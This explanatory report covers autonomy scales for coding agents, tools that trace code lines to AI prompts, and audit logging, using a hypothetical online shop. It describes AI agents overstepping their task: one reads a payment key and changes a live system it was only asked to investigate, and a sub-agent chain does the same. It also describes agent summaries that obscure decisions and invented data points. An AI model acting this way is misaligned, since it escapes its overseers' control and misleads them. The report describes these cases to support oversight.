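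Policies that permit or ban tools by name may not limit how autonomously those tools run. For example, a company that allows agents in the editor but forbids cloud agents may have less control than it thinks, since an agent in the editor can also run unattended.

Presence is still a rough measure, because someone can be at their desk without paying attention. Code.mil lists rubber-stamping, or approval without real evaluation, as a main risk of synchronous work, especially when output grows and developers are short of time.

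### One dependency update at levels 2, 4 and 5

Most programs rely on dependencies, which are packages of code that other people wrote and maintain. Suppose the shop uses one to turn orders into PDF receipts. The shop has version 5.2, and the maintainers have just released 5.3, which fixes a fault with long product names. To update, someone changes the version number in a file that lists the shop's dependencies. The edit takes seconds, but a new version can include changes the shop didn't ask for. Version 5.3 also rounds tax differently, so some receipts will differ by a cent from what the customer paid.

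At level 2, the developer asks for the update. The agent produces a diff with the new version number and suggests testing it by printing one receipt with a long product name and another with a discount. She reads the diff and the test plan, applies the change, runs the tests and opens a pull request. If she compares the discounted receipt with the payment, she may notice the missing cent. The update might take her twenty minutes, which is fine for one package but not for the hundreds that a large program can depend on.

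At level 4, an agent looks for new versions every night. It finds 5.3, changes the version number on a branch, runs the tests and opens a pull request containing the results and the maintainers' release notes. The next morning, the developer decides whether to merge it. Nobody at the shop chose this update or watched the commands run, so her decision depends on the evidence in the pull request. If the release notes mention rounding and she reads them, she can stop the update. If they don't mention it and the tests don't cover it, she will probably merge.

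Code.mil recommends level 4 for routine dependency updates, because the task is well defined and people can observe the outcome. It also recommends that teams put their approval criteria in the pull request template and that the agent refer certain cases to a person, such as a change to a security library or a licence conflict. The shop would have a licence conflict if version 5.3 included a package whose licence forbids commercial use.

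At level 5, the agent merges the update as soon as the tests pass and releases it the same night. The wrong receipts reach customers, and the shop finds out from monitoring or a complaint. The advantage is speed, which would matter if 5.3 closed a security hole that attackers were already using. Even so, Code.mil limits production releases to level 4 and prefers that a person carry them out. The shop could also let the agent merge but leave the release to a person, who would check some receipts first. The scale has no level for that arrangement.

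### Five roles and four patterns

Code.mil's scale grades what the AI may do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the user's role, and define five:

- An operator plans the work and makes the decisions, while the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. She can ask for changes, but may be unable to take over.
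- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve, such as a missing password, or needs consent for a consequential action.
- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

These roles show who does the planning, which Code.mil's scale doesn't specify. If the developer is a consultant, the receipts agent might ask her how the shop wants to round tax. If she is an approver, it would pick a rounding rule and ask her to confirm it. In either case, the agent could then open a pull request for her to merge, which would put it at level 4 on Code.mil's scale. But she is more likely to raise something the agent missed if she is a consultant, because it asks her an open question.

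Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple program that runs unattended has a lot. So a better model isn't by itself a reason for a development team to remove an approval step.

Their proposed test of autonomy partly measures capability, which makes the separation between the two less clean. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with more and more help until it reaches a required success rate. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. An agent designed to work alone would therefore get a lower rating if it failed too many of the tasks without help.

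The department's other classification, in Code.mil's *Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, describes whole workflows:

- In Pattern 1, assistive tools, a person starts, supervises and checks each use.
- In Pattern 2, delegated agents, a person starts an agent on a bounded piece of work and reviews the result.
- In Pattern 3, orchestrated systems, several agents coordinate their work. People no longer start every task, but they set the policy and approve exceptions.
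- In Pattern 4, adaptive ecosystems, software would continually redesign, release and improve itself within limits that people set. The guide, which seems to date from 2025, calls this pattern aspirational.

Code.mil matches Pattern 1 to levels 0–1, Pattern 2 to levels 1–4, Pattern 3 to levels 3–4 and Pattern 4 to levels 4–5. It stresses that the patterns are not stages of maturity. An experienced team might keep Pattern 1 for its encryption code and use Pattern 3 for releases.

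The patterns draw attention to who starts the work. Code.mil gives a dependency update that ends in a pull request as an example of Pattern 2, and says the log should attribute every action to the person who triggered it. The shop's nightly agent does this work, but a schedule triggers it, so the shop would have to decide whose name goes in the log.

### An early trial with approval at every stage

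In 2024 Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, tried HULA, an agent that left most of the six decisions to people (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024, *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*). An engineer chose an issue in Jira, and HULA, which ran on GPT-4, listed the files to change and wrote a plan. The engineer could edit both, and had to approve the plan before HULA wrote any code. She then reviewed the code and decided whether to open a pull request, which colleagues reviewed in the usual way. HULA ran error-checking tools and revised its code without asking, until the code passed or it ran out of attempts.

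Over two months, engineers used HULA on 663 issues. It produced plans for 527 of them, and the engineers approved 433. It then produced code for 376, but the engineers opened pull requests for only 95. Teams merged 56 of these, or 8% of the original issues.

The engineers approved 82% of the plans, but took only 25% of the generated code as far as a pull request. Yet in a survey of 109 users, only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue's description. The survey doesn't cover exactly the same cases as the usage data, but the gap between the approval rate and the survey result suggests that many engineers approved a plan just to see what code it would produce. That was reasonable, since approval committed them to nothing, but it makes the high approval rate poor evidence that the plans were good. The trial also can't show whether the approvals improved the code, because no group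 worked without them.

The 8% figure reflects a 2024 model and is weak evidence about today's agents. HULA went on to produce about 900 merged pull requests, according to Atlassian's *Introducing HULA*. Later designs involve people more selectively. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* describes a morning routine that sorts security issues by severity. Low-risk, reversible fixes go to a coding agent, which opens a pull request, while serious problems go to an engineer before anything changes. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a proposal for coordinating coding agents, keeps HULA's idea of working inside the team's existing tools but concentrates human effort on a few consequential decisions.

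### How much autonomy developers would accept

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied which decisions developers want to keep. They invited 8,000 Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 448 gave answers detailed enough to use. The developers wrote in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. Three language models sorted 1,535 answers about particular tasks onto a five-level scale. Two researchers coded a sample by hand, and their ratings largely matched the models'.

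At L1 on this scale, AI has no part in the task. At L2 it makes suggestions. At L3 it does the work, but the result takes effect only after the developer approves it. At L4 it decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it, and at L5 it acts alone. The median answer was L3, and 74% of answers were at L3 or below. In the other 26%, developers would let AI act without their approval (10% at L4 and 16% at L5).

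Developers accepted more autonomy for testing, review and security than for writing code, and less for design and planning. They accepted the least for a group of activities that includes mentoring, communication and learning, where the median level was L2.

Different considerations seemed to matter at different levels of autonomy. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. One said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Developers who identified more strongly with a task were less willing to give up the final sign-off, while those who found the task more demanding were more willing. This last result is a little worrying, because some demanding work is where human judgment is needed most. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend handing repetitive work to AI while protecting the difficult work that teaches developers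 judgment.

Much of the variation in accepted autonomy came from consistent differences between individuals. The type of task, the developers' feelings about it and their measured traits together explained only about 7% of the variation, and adding these individual differences raised this to 49%. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the autonomy developers say they actually grant, where differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance and differences between activities explained 2.1%. If a team has no explicit rule, the level of autonomy may therefore depend heavily on who picks up the task.

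The survey covers one company that strongly encourages AI use. It measures preferences, so it can't show whether the developers who want to sign off on the work would check it well.

### What a single number hides

The same number can mean different things on different scales. A pull request that waits for a person to merge it is level 4 on Code.mil's scale but L3 on Choudhuri and colleagues' scale. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the person who merges it is an approver, which is the fourth level. A company rule against agents above level 3 would allow such pull requests under Choudhuri and colleagues' scale but forbid them under the other two.

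New scales keep appearing, including one from L0 to L5 described in the University of Gothenburg's *Levels of automated code development*. Zhenhan Chen and colleagues, who created the scale, argue that software engineers lack a shared language for how much work they delegate to AI.

Researchers have good reason to use a single scale. Choudhuri and colleagues considered a framework that grades information gathering, analysis, decisions and actions separately, but chose a single scale because it let them compare tasks as different as mentoring and testing.

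A single number is less helpful for setting permissions. Suppose one of the shop's agents can change only version numbers, while another can read customer records, install software and contact any website. If neither can merge its own pull requests, both are at level 4, but the second could do far more damage before anyone sees its code. Code.mil therefore tells teams to define each agent's access separately and keep it to the minimum. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of 860 Microsoft developers by some of the same researchers as *You Shall Not Pass!*, found that developers' recurring demands included explicit limits on AI's authority and minimal access. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) keeps a five-level scale but bases it on four separate dimensions of authority.

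Named roles may also be hard to use in practice. Wu and colleagues planned to use Feng's five roles in their survey, but people who tried a pilot version found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. The pilot was small, so it is only weak evidence that developers would struggle with the roles in daily use.

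Through a working group, the department is also considering whether to restructure its own scale to suit asynchronous work better and to match comparable industry frameworks. The need is visible in the guide, which labels level 1 as synchronous but recommends levels 1 to 2 for a security scan that runs overnight. Code.mil considers the current version fit for use in the meantime.

A team can keep the level number as shorthand and write out the decisions next to it. For example, a shop might write this for its receipts package: "Level 4: The agent starts every night. It may edit only the dependency files and run the tests in a sandbox without customer data. A developer reads the release notes before merging, and the engineer on duty decides when to release."

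## Can a line of code be traced to the request behind it?

A team may need to find out, months later, why someone made a decision. The usual place to look is the version history, which most programmers keep in Git. Its `git blame` command lists each line of a file with the last commit that changed it. Each commit records an author, a date and a message.

Suppose the online shop sometimes sells its last jacket to two customers at once. The developer asks the agent in her editor how to prevent this. It offers three options: reserve an item when a customer puts it in the basket, reserve it when the customer starts to pay, or refund whoever pays second. She picks the second option and adds that the bank's security check can take 25 minutes, so the reservation should last 30. The agent writes a plan. She replies "go ahead", and it edits six files. One of the new lines is `hold_minutes = 30`.

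A year later, a colleague wants to cut the reservation to 10 minutes, because popular items look sold out when they aren't. `git blame` gives him the developer's name, the date and the message "Reserve stock at checkout". If the message includes the number of the original request, he can also read the complaint about the jacket. Neither the message nor the complaint mentions the bank. If he makes the change, customers with slow banks will lose items while paying for them.

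A developer who had worked out the 30 minutes alone would probably remember why, but here the reasoning is in a chat. Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracybot* that such chats are easily lost and invisible to teammates. Cognition (2026), which makes the coding agent Devin, traces the problem to Git's origins in 2005, when developers emailed changes to each other and recorded little more than the lines that differed.

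Commits can also be too coarse. Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026), in *Choose Your Own Adventure*, interviewed eight developers who program with AI. One tried to commit after every AI change but found this annoying and often forgot. Another wanted to see which parts of the code were AI-generated and which prompts had produced them.

### Labels in commits and comments

The simplest remedy is to label commits that an agent helped with. Programmers often end a commit message with a trailer, a line in a fixed format that software can read. Cursor adds the trailer "Made with Cursor" to commits and pull requests that its agent creates, unless the user or a company administrator turns this off. The shop's colleague would learn from the trailer that an agent had helped with the commit, but not which lines it wrote or why.

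Some developers label AI-generated code with a comment in the code itself. Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025), in *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, collected 613 examples from GitHub. In 69%, the comment marked a particular piece of code, and in the rest it covered a whole file. About a third of the examples gave some context, such as the date, the prompt or a link to the ChatGPT conversation. Such a link could answer the colleague's question if it still worked.

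Few developers always label AI-generated code. Kashif and colleagues also surveyed 111 developers who used such code, and found that 13.5% always declared it, 63.1% sometimes did and 23.4% never did. About 19% said they included the prompt. Those who declared AI code mostly wanted to find it again for review and debugging. Those who didn't often said they had edited it so heavily that it had become their own, or that declaring it was pointless. One wrote, "I don't self-declare using a spell-checker". The survey dates from autumn 2024, when most respondents were using ChatGPT, so the percentages may have changed.

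In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) analysed 14,300 GitHub commits that mentioned AI tools. Only 29.5% explicitly credited a tool with the work. The rate was 80.5% for commits that mentioned Claude and 9.0% for those that mentioned Copilot.

Kraishan searched for the names of tools, so the sample leaves out people who used AI without mentioning it. Most of the commits without explicit credit only refer to a tool, as in "add Copilot support", and may contain no AI-written code. The results therefore don't show that developers hide 70% of their AI-written code.

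Kraishan attributes the gap between Claude and Copilot mainly to the different norms of their users. Default settings could also explain much of it. Explicit credit rose from 6% of commits in July 2025 to 59% in September, then settled at around 40%. That seems very fast for a change in norms. When software adds the credit, its presence or absence may reflect a setting that nobody on the project chose.

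### A course that made labels compulsory

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied a university course that required such records. In autumn 2026, 18 pairs of students had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. They had to write a dated specification before producing the code it described, and save every agent session. Each commit needed two trailers, `Agent:` for the tool and `Spec:` for the specification.

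In the median project, 69% of commits had both trailers, and in three projects none did. Only 48% of the commits attributed to agents fell within two hours of a saved session. Overall, 39% of the added lines came from commits that pointed to an existing specification. Seven teams could trace more than 90% of their lines this way, but two teams that together delivered half of all the code could trace almost none.

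A link to a specification can also be worthless. One team traced 100% of its lines, but 99.5% of its code was filler that the application never used, generated by a script to reach the target. Agents committed 69% of the specifications, and some prompts were as brief as "you can write the spec". Someone who follows a line back to its specification may therefore find only more text written by the agent.

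Asking the students wouldn't have filled the gaps reliably. For 15 of them, Pinto and colleagues could compare the share of code the students said they had written with the share declared in their commits, and found no relationship. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to rely on people's memory of who wrote what.

One team replaced its Git history with a forged one after a student asked the agent for specifications that would appear to date from the project's first day. Of the 22 commits that added specifications, three had dates before the repository existed, and 13 had times ending in zero seconds, which would happen by chance in about one commit in 60. GitHub's activity log showed the replacement, and GitHub still held the original 39 commits, which contained no specifications. Pinto and colleagues conclude that rules like these need evidence from outside the repository.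 Professional developers can rewrite a Git history just as easily, although they don't work for grades.

### Linking lines to conversations

Several newer tools record the link automatically while the agent works. Many store it in a Git note, a short text that Git attaches to a commit but keeps separately. Adding a note doesn't change the commit or its hash, the identifier Git calculates from the commit's contents.

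Git AI, an open-source extension that is now part of OpenAI, links lines of code to the agent sessions that produced them. According to its documentation, it saves a checkpoint after each edit or command by the agent, comparing the files with their previous state. It marks the agent's changes as AI-written and any changes the developer made in between as human-written. When the developer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a note, which might record that lines 1–8 and 10–21 of a file came from one session and line 9 from another. The note also names the agent, the model and the person, and links to the full conversation. Git AI doesn't use the code's appearance to determine whether an AI wrote it.

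Cursor Blame does something similar inside Cursor's editor. It labels code as Tab (an accepted inline suggestion), Agent or Human, and names the model that wrote the agent's code. Hovering over an AI-written line shows a summary of the conversation. The feature is off by default and available only on Cursor's Enterprise plan.

According to Albu and colleagues, PromptTrace links each line of code to the single prompt that introduced it, and each prompt to the diff it produced. Their own tool, Tracybot, links each line to a group of prompts that they call a Tasklet. A Tasklet contains the build prompt, which made the agent change the code, the planning prompts that led up to it, and the agent's replies. In the shop's case, "go ahead" is the build prompt, and the messages about reservations and the bank are planning prompts.

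Cognition supports Agent Trace, a shared format for linking code to the requests behind it. The company argues that if developers saved every prompt as a comment, the comments would soon bury their code.

### How Tracybot follows a change

Tracybot saves a hidden snapshot of the developer's current version just before the agent changes any files, and another when the agent has finished. The difference between the two is the agent's work alone, even if the developer had her own unfinished changes in the same file. The snapshots stay on her machine and outside the branch's history, so `git blame` works as before.

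When she commits, Tracybot removes the snapshots of files she didn't commit, then attaches a Git note that links the commit to the remaining snapshots. Her colleagues would never receive a scratch file where the agent had tried out an idea, for example. The note and the remaining snapshots then go to the shared repository, where colleagues can see the same trace.

Programmers often tidy up their commits before sharing them. If the developer amends her last commit to fix a spelling mistake, Git creates a new commit with a new hash, and the note stays attached to the old commit. Tracybot then merges the snapshot records and attaches a new note to the new commit. Git AI also handles rewritten histories, but its documentation lists some gaps, including `git mv`, the command for moving or renaming a file.

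Tracybot must also decide when to stop attributing an edited line to the agent. The conversation behind the line is still relevant if the developer only reformats it, but may not be if she rewrites the logic. Tracybot compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a metric from machine translation that scores how many short runs of words two texts share, from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.75, a threshold that users can change, the code stays attributed to the agent.

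In the standard formula, when the two texts are equally long, BLEU is the fourth root of *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄. Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the new text that also occur in the old one, *p*₂ is the share of two-word runs, and so on. Suppose someone replaces one word in the middle of an eight-word block, and all the words are different. Then 7 of the 8 single words survive, 5 of the 7 pairs, 3 of the 6 triples and 1 of the 5 runs of four:

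(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.50

This is below the threshold, so the block now counts as human. The same replacement in the middle of a 20-word block gives:

(19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

That block is still credited to the agent. So if the colleague changes 30 to 10, the length of the block can determine who gets credit for the line. In the longer block, the line would set a 10-minute reservation but be traced to a conversation that contains the case for 30. A score based on shared words can't distinguish a harmless renaming from a change of policy.

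### What "go ahead" leads back to

The methods give the shop's colleague very different answers when he looks up `hold_minutes = 30`:

| Method | What he finds |
|---|---|
| `git blame` | The developer's name, the date and "Reserve stock at checkout" |
| Label in the commit message | The same, plus the fact that an agent helped |
| Cursor Blame | The model and a short summary of the conversation |
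| Git AI | The agent, the model, a one-sentence summary and a link to the whole session |
| PromptTrace | "Go ahead" and the diff that followed |
| Tracybot | The three options, her choice, the 25-minute bank check, the plan and "go ahead" |

PromptTrace finds the exact prompt that produced the line, but that prompt doesn't explain the line. Albu and colleagues designed Tasklets for such cases. These cases seem to be common, since 13% of the 741 prompts that Pinto and colleagues recovered from the students' sessions had three words or fewer.

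A summary might mention the bank, but it could easily leave it out. In an example from Git AI, the summary records that a developer asked the agent to check a password against the stored one and reject bad logins, but it doesn't include why he asked or whether he considered alternatives. The full session would contain that information, though perhaps among several unrelated tasks from the same day.

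Tracybot does best here, provided it groups the prompts correctly. With OpenCode, a coding agent, it can tell prompts apart by whether they were sent in planning or building mode. With Claude Code and Codex, it takes up to five of the session's earlier prompts that changed no files, so the reason would be missing if the developer had mentioned the bank seven prompts earlier. If she had known about the bank but typed only "make it 30 minutes", none of these tools could recover the reason.

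She could also have written "30 minutes because the bank check can take 25" in the commit message. That would have helped the colleague more than any of the tools, but she would have had to realise that someone might ask. For larger decisions, Tracybot can turn a Tasklet into a decision record, a short document kept with the code. It fills in the problem, the options and the choice, and the developer adds the reasons and the consequences.

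The evidence for Tracybot is still thin. Albu and colleagues first showed it to a focus group of five practitioners and two students, who thought it fitted well into the editor and asked for improvements, including a history of earlier Tasklets for each line. In a later survey of 24 people, 21 rated the Tasklet at least 4 out of 6 for representing a developer's intent clearly, and 17 rated the interface at least 4 for intuitiveness. In four of the survey's five examples of code attribution, more than 83% of participants agreed with Tracybot's result. But they were judging screenshots, and 19 of the 24 had at most two years of professional experience. Nobody has tested whether people understand a change better with Tracybot than without it.

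Some lines are added because a test failed, without a new request from a person. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records these cases. A model writes a program, a model writes tests for it, and the system asks for repairs until the program passes or the attempts run out. For every piece of code that changes, a database keeps the failed test, its output and the model's explanation of the repair. In trials on 30 small programming tasks, about 30% of the pieces of code had such a record.

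This kind of record would help with an odd-looking line that handles a rare case, but not with `hold_minutes = 30` unless that line had once failed a test. It also traces a line back only as far as a test that a model invented, and the model's explanation of its own repair could be wrong.

### What can be traced in each way of working

The line-tracking tools work best when an agent edits files directly. Tracybot traces only the agents it connects to. Git AI treats any code the developer changes between the agent's runs as human-written, which would include code pasted from a chat window.

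| Way of working | How a line can lead back to a request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone chat | The developer adds the prompt or a link to the chat by hand | Pasted code looks like her own |
| Editor plug-in (inline suggestions) | Cursor Blame can mark the line as an accepted suggestion | There is often no written request to find |
| AI-first workspace | A tool such as Git AI or Tracybot links the line to a session or a group of prompts | The team must set up the tool before the work begins |
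| API integration | The team's script can put the issue number and the version of the prompt template in the commit | The template is the same for every task, so the issue has to explain this one |
| Agentic platform | The line leads to a commit, then a pull request, then the task | The task may be one vague sentence, with the agent's own choices recorded only in its log |

Git AI also supports several background agents, including Codex Cloud and Devin, so it can link single lines of code to the record that an agentic platform already keeps. For an audit, a team would also need records of commands and access.

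### Authorship, storage and privacy

Some of Tracybot's survey participants objected that much code has more than one author. If an agent writes a function and a developer reworks half of it, labeling the function "human" or "agent" is misleading. These participants asked for a view that shows authorship in layers. Cursor Blame assigns each contributor a percentage of a commit, but these percentages can be wrong too. In *Cursor 2.4*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user reported getting credit for 30% of a change that the agent had written entirely.

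Mixed authorship is a bigger problem for statistics than for explanations. A company that wants to know how much of its code AI wrote needs accurate labels. The colleague at the shop only wants to know why the reservation lasts 30 minutes, so who typed the number matters little to him. A tool could keep the link to the conversation after a person edits the line, and show the edit beside it.

Some participants also worried about storage, because Tracybot adds snapshots and conversations to the repository. TraceCoder's databases were typically 52 to 68 kilobytes and at most 480, but its programs were small too. Git AI stores only links to conversations in the repository. It warns that updates can still interfere with each other when hundreds of developers write notes to the same place, and it recommends its hosted service for large teams. This keeps the repository small, but the explanations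 then depend on a separate service remaining available.

Albu and colleagues object that summaries omit the options the developer rejected and the reasons for the choice. If the colleague doesn't know that she considered reserving items in the basket, he may suggest it again. The case for summaries is that people may not read anything longer. One developer whom Exarhakos and colleagues interviewed thought a full history of prompts could be too complicated for a reviewer, and didn't care how the code came about if it worked. Another thought the history would show him where to look for errors. The researchers' tool, EvoGraph, draws the history as a branching graph, so abandoned attempts stay visible. The 20 people who tried it found it easier to track the AI's changes with the graph than with an ordinary chat interface.

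The most serious objection may be surveillance. A stored conversation can reveal how often a developer asks for help, what she doesn't understand and how long she takes. Some of Tracybot's participants warned that companies could use it to monitor staff. Git AI's *Changelog* describes dashboards on which team leads can see usage patterns and live activity, though only the person who created a session can read its transcript. That rule protects developers but stops colleagues from reading the reasoning they need. Tracybot shares the conversation with everyone who has access to the repository, and Albu and colleagues leave rules that would restrict this for future work. If the shop used Git AI's service, the colleague would have to ask the developer to look up the session for him. If she had left the company, he might get only the one-sentence summary.

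## What must be logged for an audit, and who answers for the code?

A link from a line of code to a conversation can't explain an action that changed no code. Suppose card payments at the online shop sometimes fail, and the developer asks the agent in her editor to find out why. The agent opens a settings file that contains the secret key for the shop's account with its payment provider, and uses the key to download last week's failed payments. Most failed because the shop stopped waiting after 10 seconds. The agent raises the limit to 30 seconds on the live system and adds two lines of code that show customers a "please wait" message.

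The developer commits the two lines. Three months later, the payment provider warns that someone has used the shop's key from an unknown address. An investigator checks the Git history and finds only the "please wait" message, because the agent's other steps changed no files in the repository. The provider's log may show the download under the shop's key, but it doesn't show that an agent was using the key.

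The harness carries out each of the model's requests, so it is the natural place to keep an audit trail. Mandl and Mandl list logging, permission limits and human approval among the prerequisites for using agents in production work. But Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of developers log or audit what their agents do.

### What a usable record holds

| Item | In the payment task | Why an investigator needs it |
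|---|---|---|
| The request | "Find out why card payments fail" | It shows whether the agent exceeded its task. Nobody asked it to change the live system. |
| The requester | The developer, or for a scheduled run, the person who set up the schedule | It gives the investigator someone to ask. |
| Model and version | The exact model, and the version of the harness | If one version turns out to be faulty, the team can find everything it worked on. |
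| Instructions in force | The rule files and permission settings as they stood that day | They show whether the agent broke a rule or nobody had written one. |
| Each tool call and its result | Opened the settings file, downloaded the payments, changed the limit from 10 to 30 | For actions that left the code alone, this may be the only evidence. The result shows whether an attempt succeeded. |
| Approvals | Who allowed the change to the live system and what they saw, or the setting that let it through | They separate a person's decision from a default. |
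| Final disposition | Code merged, live limit still at 30 | It shows what remains to be undone. Rejecting the code would not have reset the limit. |

The harness should record the tool calls themselves, because an agent's closing summary may omit some. If the agent runs a script called `update.sh`, even an exact record may show only that name, so the investigator will also need the script's contents and the logs of any system the script accessed. Including the same run number in all of these logs makes them much easier to match.

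The people and agents a log describes also shouldn't be able to alter it. The students were able to replace their Git history with a forged one because they controlled the repository. A company can send its logs to a separate store where developers and agents can add entries but not change them.

A complete log can itself leak secrets. If it includes the contents of the settings file, it contains the payment key. The shop can record that the agent opened the file and mask the key. Code.mil recommends similar masking for agents' output, with precise rules such as replacing anything formatted like an internet address, and advises teams to test the rules on made-up secrets first.

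### Why a second run can't replace the record

An agent given the same task again may not repeat what it did, even with the same model version and inputs (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, 2026). A model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates, and small differences add up over an agent's steps. If an agent takes 40 steps and each has an independent 98% chance of matching the original, the whole run has a 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, chance of matching.

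The list of failed payments has changed too, and the limit is already 30 seconds, so the agent may find no fault. It may also do something new to the live system.

Because of this randomness, Bhave and colleagues see little value in version-controlling the models, but they still suggest recording which model version was used for each commit.

### When agents start other agents

Suppose instead that the developer asks a coordinating agent to "make the checkout more reliable". The coordinating agent starts a second agent to investigate failed payments, and the second starts a third to "fix the 10-second limit". The third agent changes the live system. Its log shows that it correctly followed a clear instruction from the second agent, but the developer never mentioned the limit or the live system.

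Code.mil warns that actions by such sub-agents can be hard to trace back to what a person originally wanted. For every action, it tells teams to log the original objective, the agent that gave the instruction, and the tool or resource used. Teams could also give each run a number and record the number of the run that started it, so that an investigator can trace a third agent's actions back to the developer. If one of these records is missing, the runs that follow from it can't be traced to a person.

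People also appear less often in these logs. In one Code.mil example, a team of agents analyses the requirements for a new feature, writes the code, plans the tests and reviews security. The technical lead sets the objective, decides how to handle one security finding, and approves the pull request with one modification. The log might contain hundreds of actions but only a few human decisions. Code.mil therefore recommends that a person review the coordinator's plan before work starts, and that the team define which tasks the coordinator may hand out. The shop could have ruled out changes to the live system when defining those tasks.

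### What each way of working leaves out

| Way of working | Typical gap in the default record | What an organisation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone chat | The conversation may be in a personal account that the company can't see | Company accounts with exportable conversations; a short decision record when advice shapes the design |
| Editor plug-in (inline suggestions) | The repository has no list of the suggestions the developer accepted or the code the plug-in sent to the vendor | Vendor usage logs, where available; a record of the plug-in's version and settings |
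| AI-first workspace | The log is on the developer's machine, and commands run under her login | A central copy of the harness's log; a separate account for the agent |
| API integration | Anything the script's author didn't think to save | The filled-in prompt, the reply, the model version and a run number for every call |
| Agentic platform | Effects inside connected services, which the session log may not show | Logs from those services; an export of session logs before the vendor deletes them |

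An API integration is probably the easiest to fix, because one change to the script covers every later call. Standalone chat is the hardest, since the organisation may not know that anyone used it. Code.mil treats unapproved tools as a separate risk because their use leaves no audit trail. A ban could make this worse. Bhave and colleagues argue that prohibiting AI in scientific programming would only lead people to use it secretly.

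Code.mil sets no traceability requirement when a developer asks a chatbot for general design advice, though it recommends writing down decisions that the advice influenced.

### Agent accounts and independent approval

An agent in an editor often works with the developer's own credentials, the passwords and keys that identify her to other systems. It can then do anything she can, and those systems record its actions under her name. Code.mil advises teams to treat an agent's access like that of a service account, an account that belongs to a program. The team should keep that access to a minimum and review it regularly.

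If the payment agent had had its own account, the shop could have let it read failed payments without letting it change the live system. The provider's log would also have shown which downloads were the agent's and which were the developer's, and the shop could have shut off the agent without locking her out. But an account called "payments-agent" doesn't identify who gave the agent its task, so the log also needs to include that person's name.

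Giving an agent its own account can also weaken a common safeguard. Many teams require someone other than the author to approve a pull request. This rule stops a developer from approving a pull request that the agent opened under her name, but if the agent opened it under its own name, the system may count her as a second person. She could then assign the agent a change, approve it and merge it without any colleague seeing it. To prevent this, the rule has to exclude the person who assigned the task as well as the account that opened the pull request.

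For military software, Code.mil advises programmes to specify, at each level of autonomy, which approvals must come from government staff and which can come from contractors.

### A trial under nuclear quality rules

Bhave and colleagues tried many of these controls at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory while working on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive fuel for fusion power, moves through materials. Its developers follow NQA-1, a nuclear quality standard with around 150 software requirements, including documented procedures and a check by someone other than the person who produced the work.

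The team used coding agents to add two validation cases, which compare the program's predictions with published measurements. For the first, they used Claude Code to reproduce a model from an earlier paper. For the second, they used Codex to develop a model where none existed. In both cases, an AGENTS.md file set out the rules, and the agent asked for an issue number before it began. The developers linked the session logs to the work, which took about 70 commits in the second case.

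The laboratory counts the person directing the agent as the author, however much of the code the agent wrote. Another person therefore has to review the code. If the agent counted as the author, the developer who prompted it could claim to be the independent reviewer. The laboratory allows AI to check the work first, but an AI review can't replace the human one.

Human checks found errors that mattered. In the first case, the amount of trapped tritium should change as follows:

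change in trapped tritium = newly trapped − escaped − released as heat repairs the material

The agent left out the last term, following an omission in the original paper, so the model kept too much tritium trapped. Human review and extensive testing revealed the error, which automated checks alone had missed. In the second case, the agent had to read data points from a graph. It missed some and invented others without expressing any doubt, and the developers eventually read the graph by hand.

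The rules required a human-readable version of the logs, but the AI-written summaries shortened or obscured the agent's actual decisions "in notable ways". A reviewer relying on them could have missed the choices that most needed checking. Bhave and colleagues suggest adding instructions to AGENTS.md to preserve important decisions and prompts. Their experience suggests this won't be enough, because the agents overlooked written instructions during long sessions.

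The raw log is safer evidence than a summary, and the team can keep it more reliably with a pre-commit hook, a small program that Git runs before it saves a commit. The hook can copy the session log into the commit whether or not the agent follows its instructions. Because these logs soon take up a lot of space, Bhave and colleagues propose keeping recent ones in full and compressing or simplifying older ones. Simplifying them would bring back some of the problem with summaries, so compression seems the better choice for anything an auditor might need.

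The team estimates that a case of this kind took about six hours with an agent, while an earlier one took four to five days, but warns that the comparison is uncontrolled. The trial covers only two cases, and the people who designed the rules also carried them out. One co-author submitted the first case and another merged it. This satisfies the rule that someone else must review the work, but outsiders might have been more critical. The trial shows that a team can work this way under strict rules, but it doesn't show how many errors the rules prevent.

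### What laws and standards require

The logging and oversight duties in the EU AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the systems effectively, which includes being able to override or stop them and staying aware of the tendency to trust their output too much.

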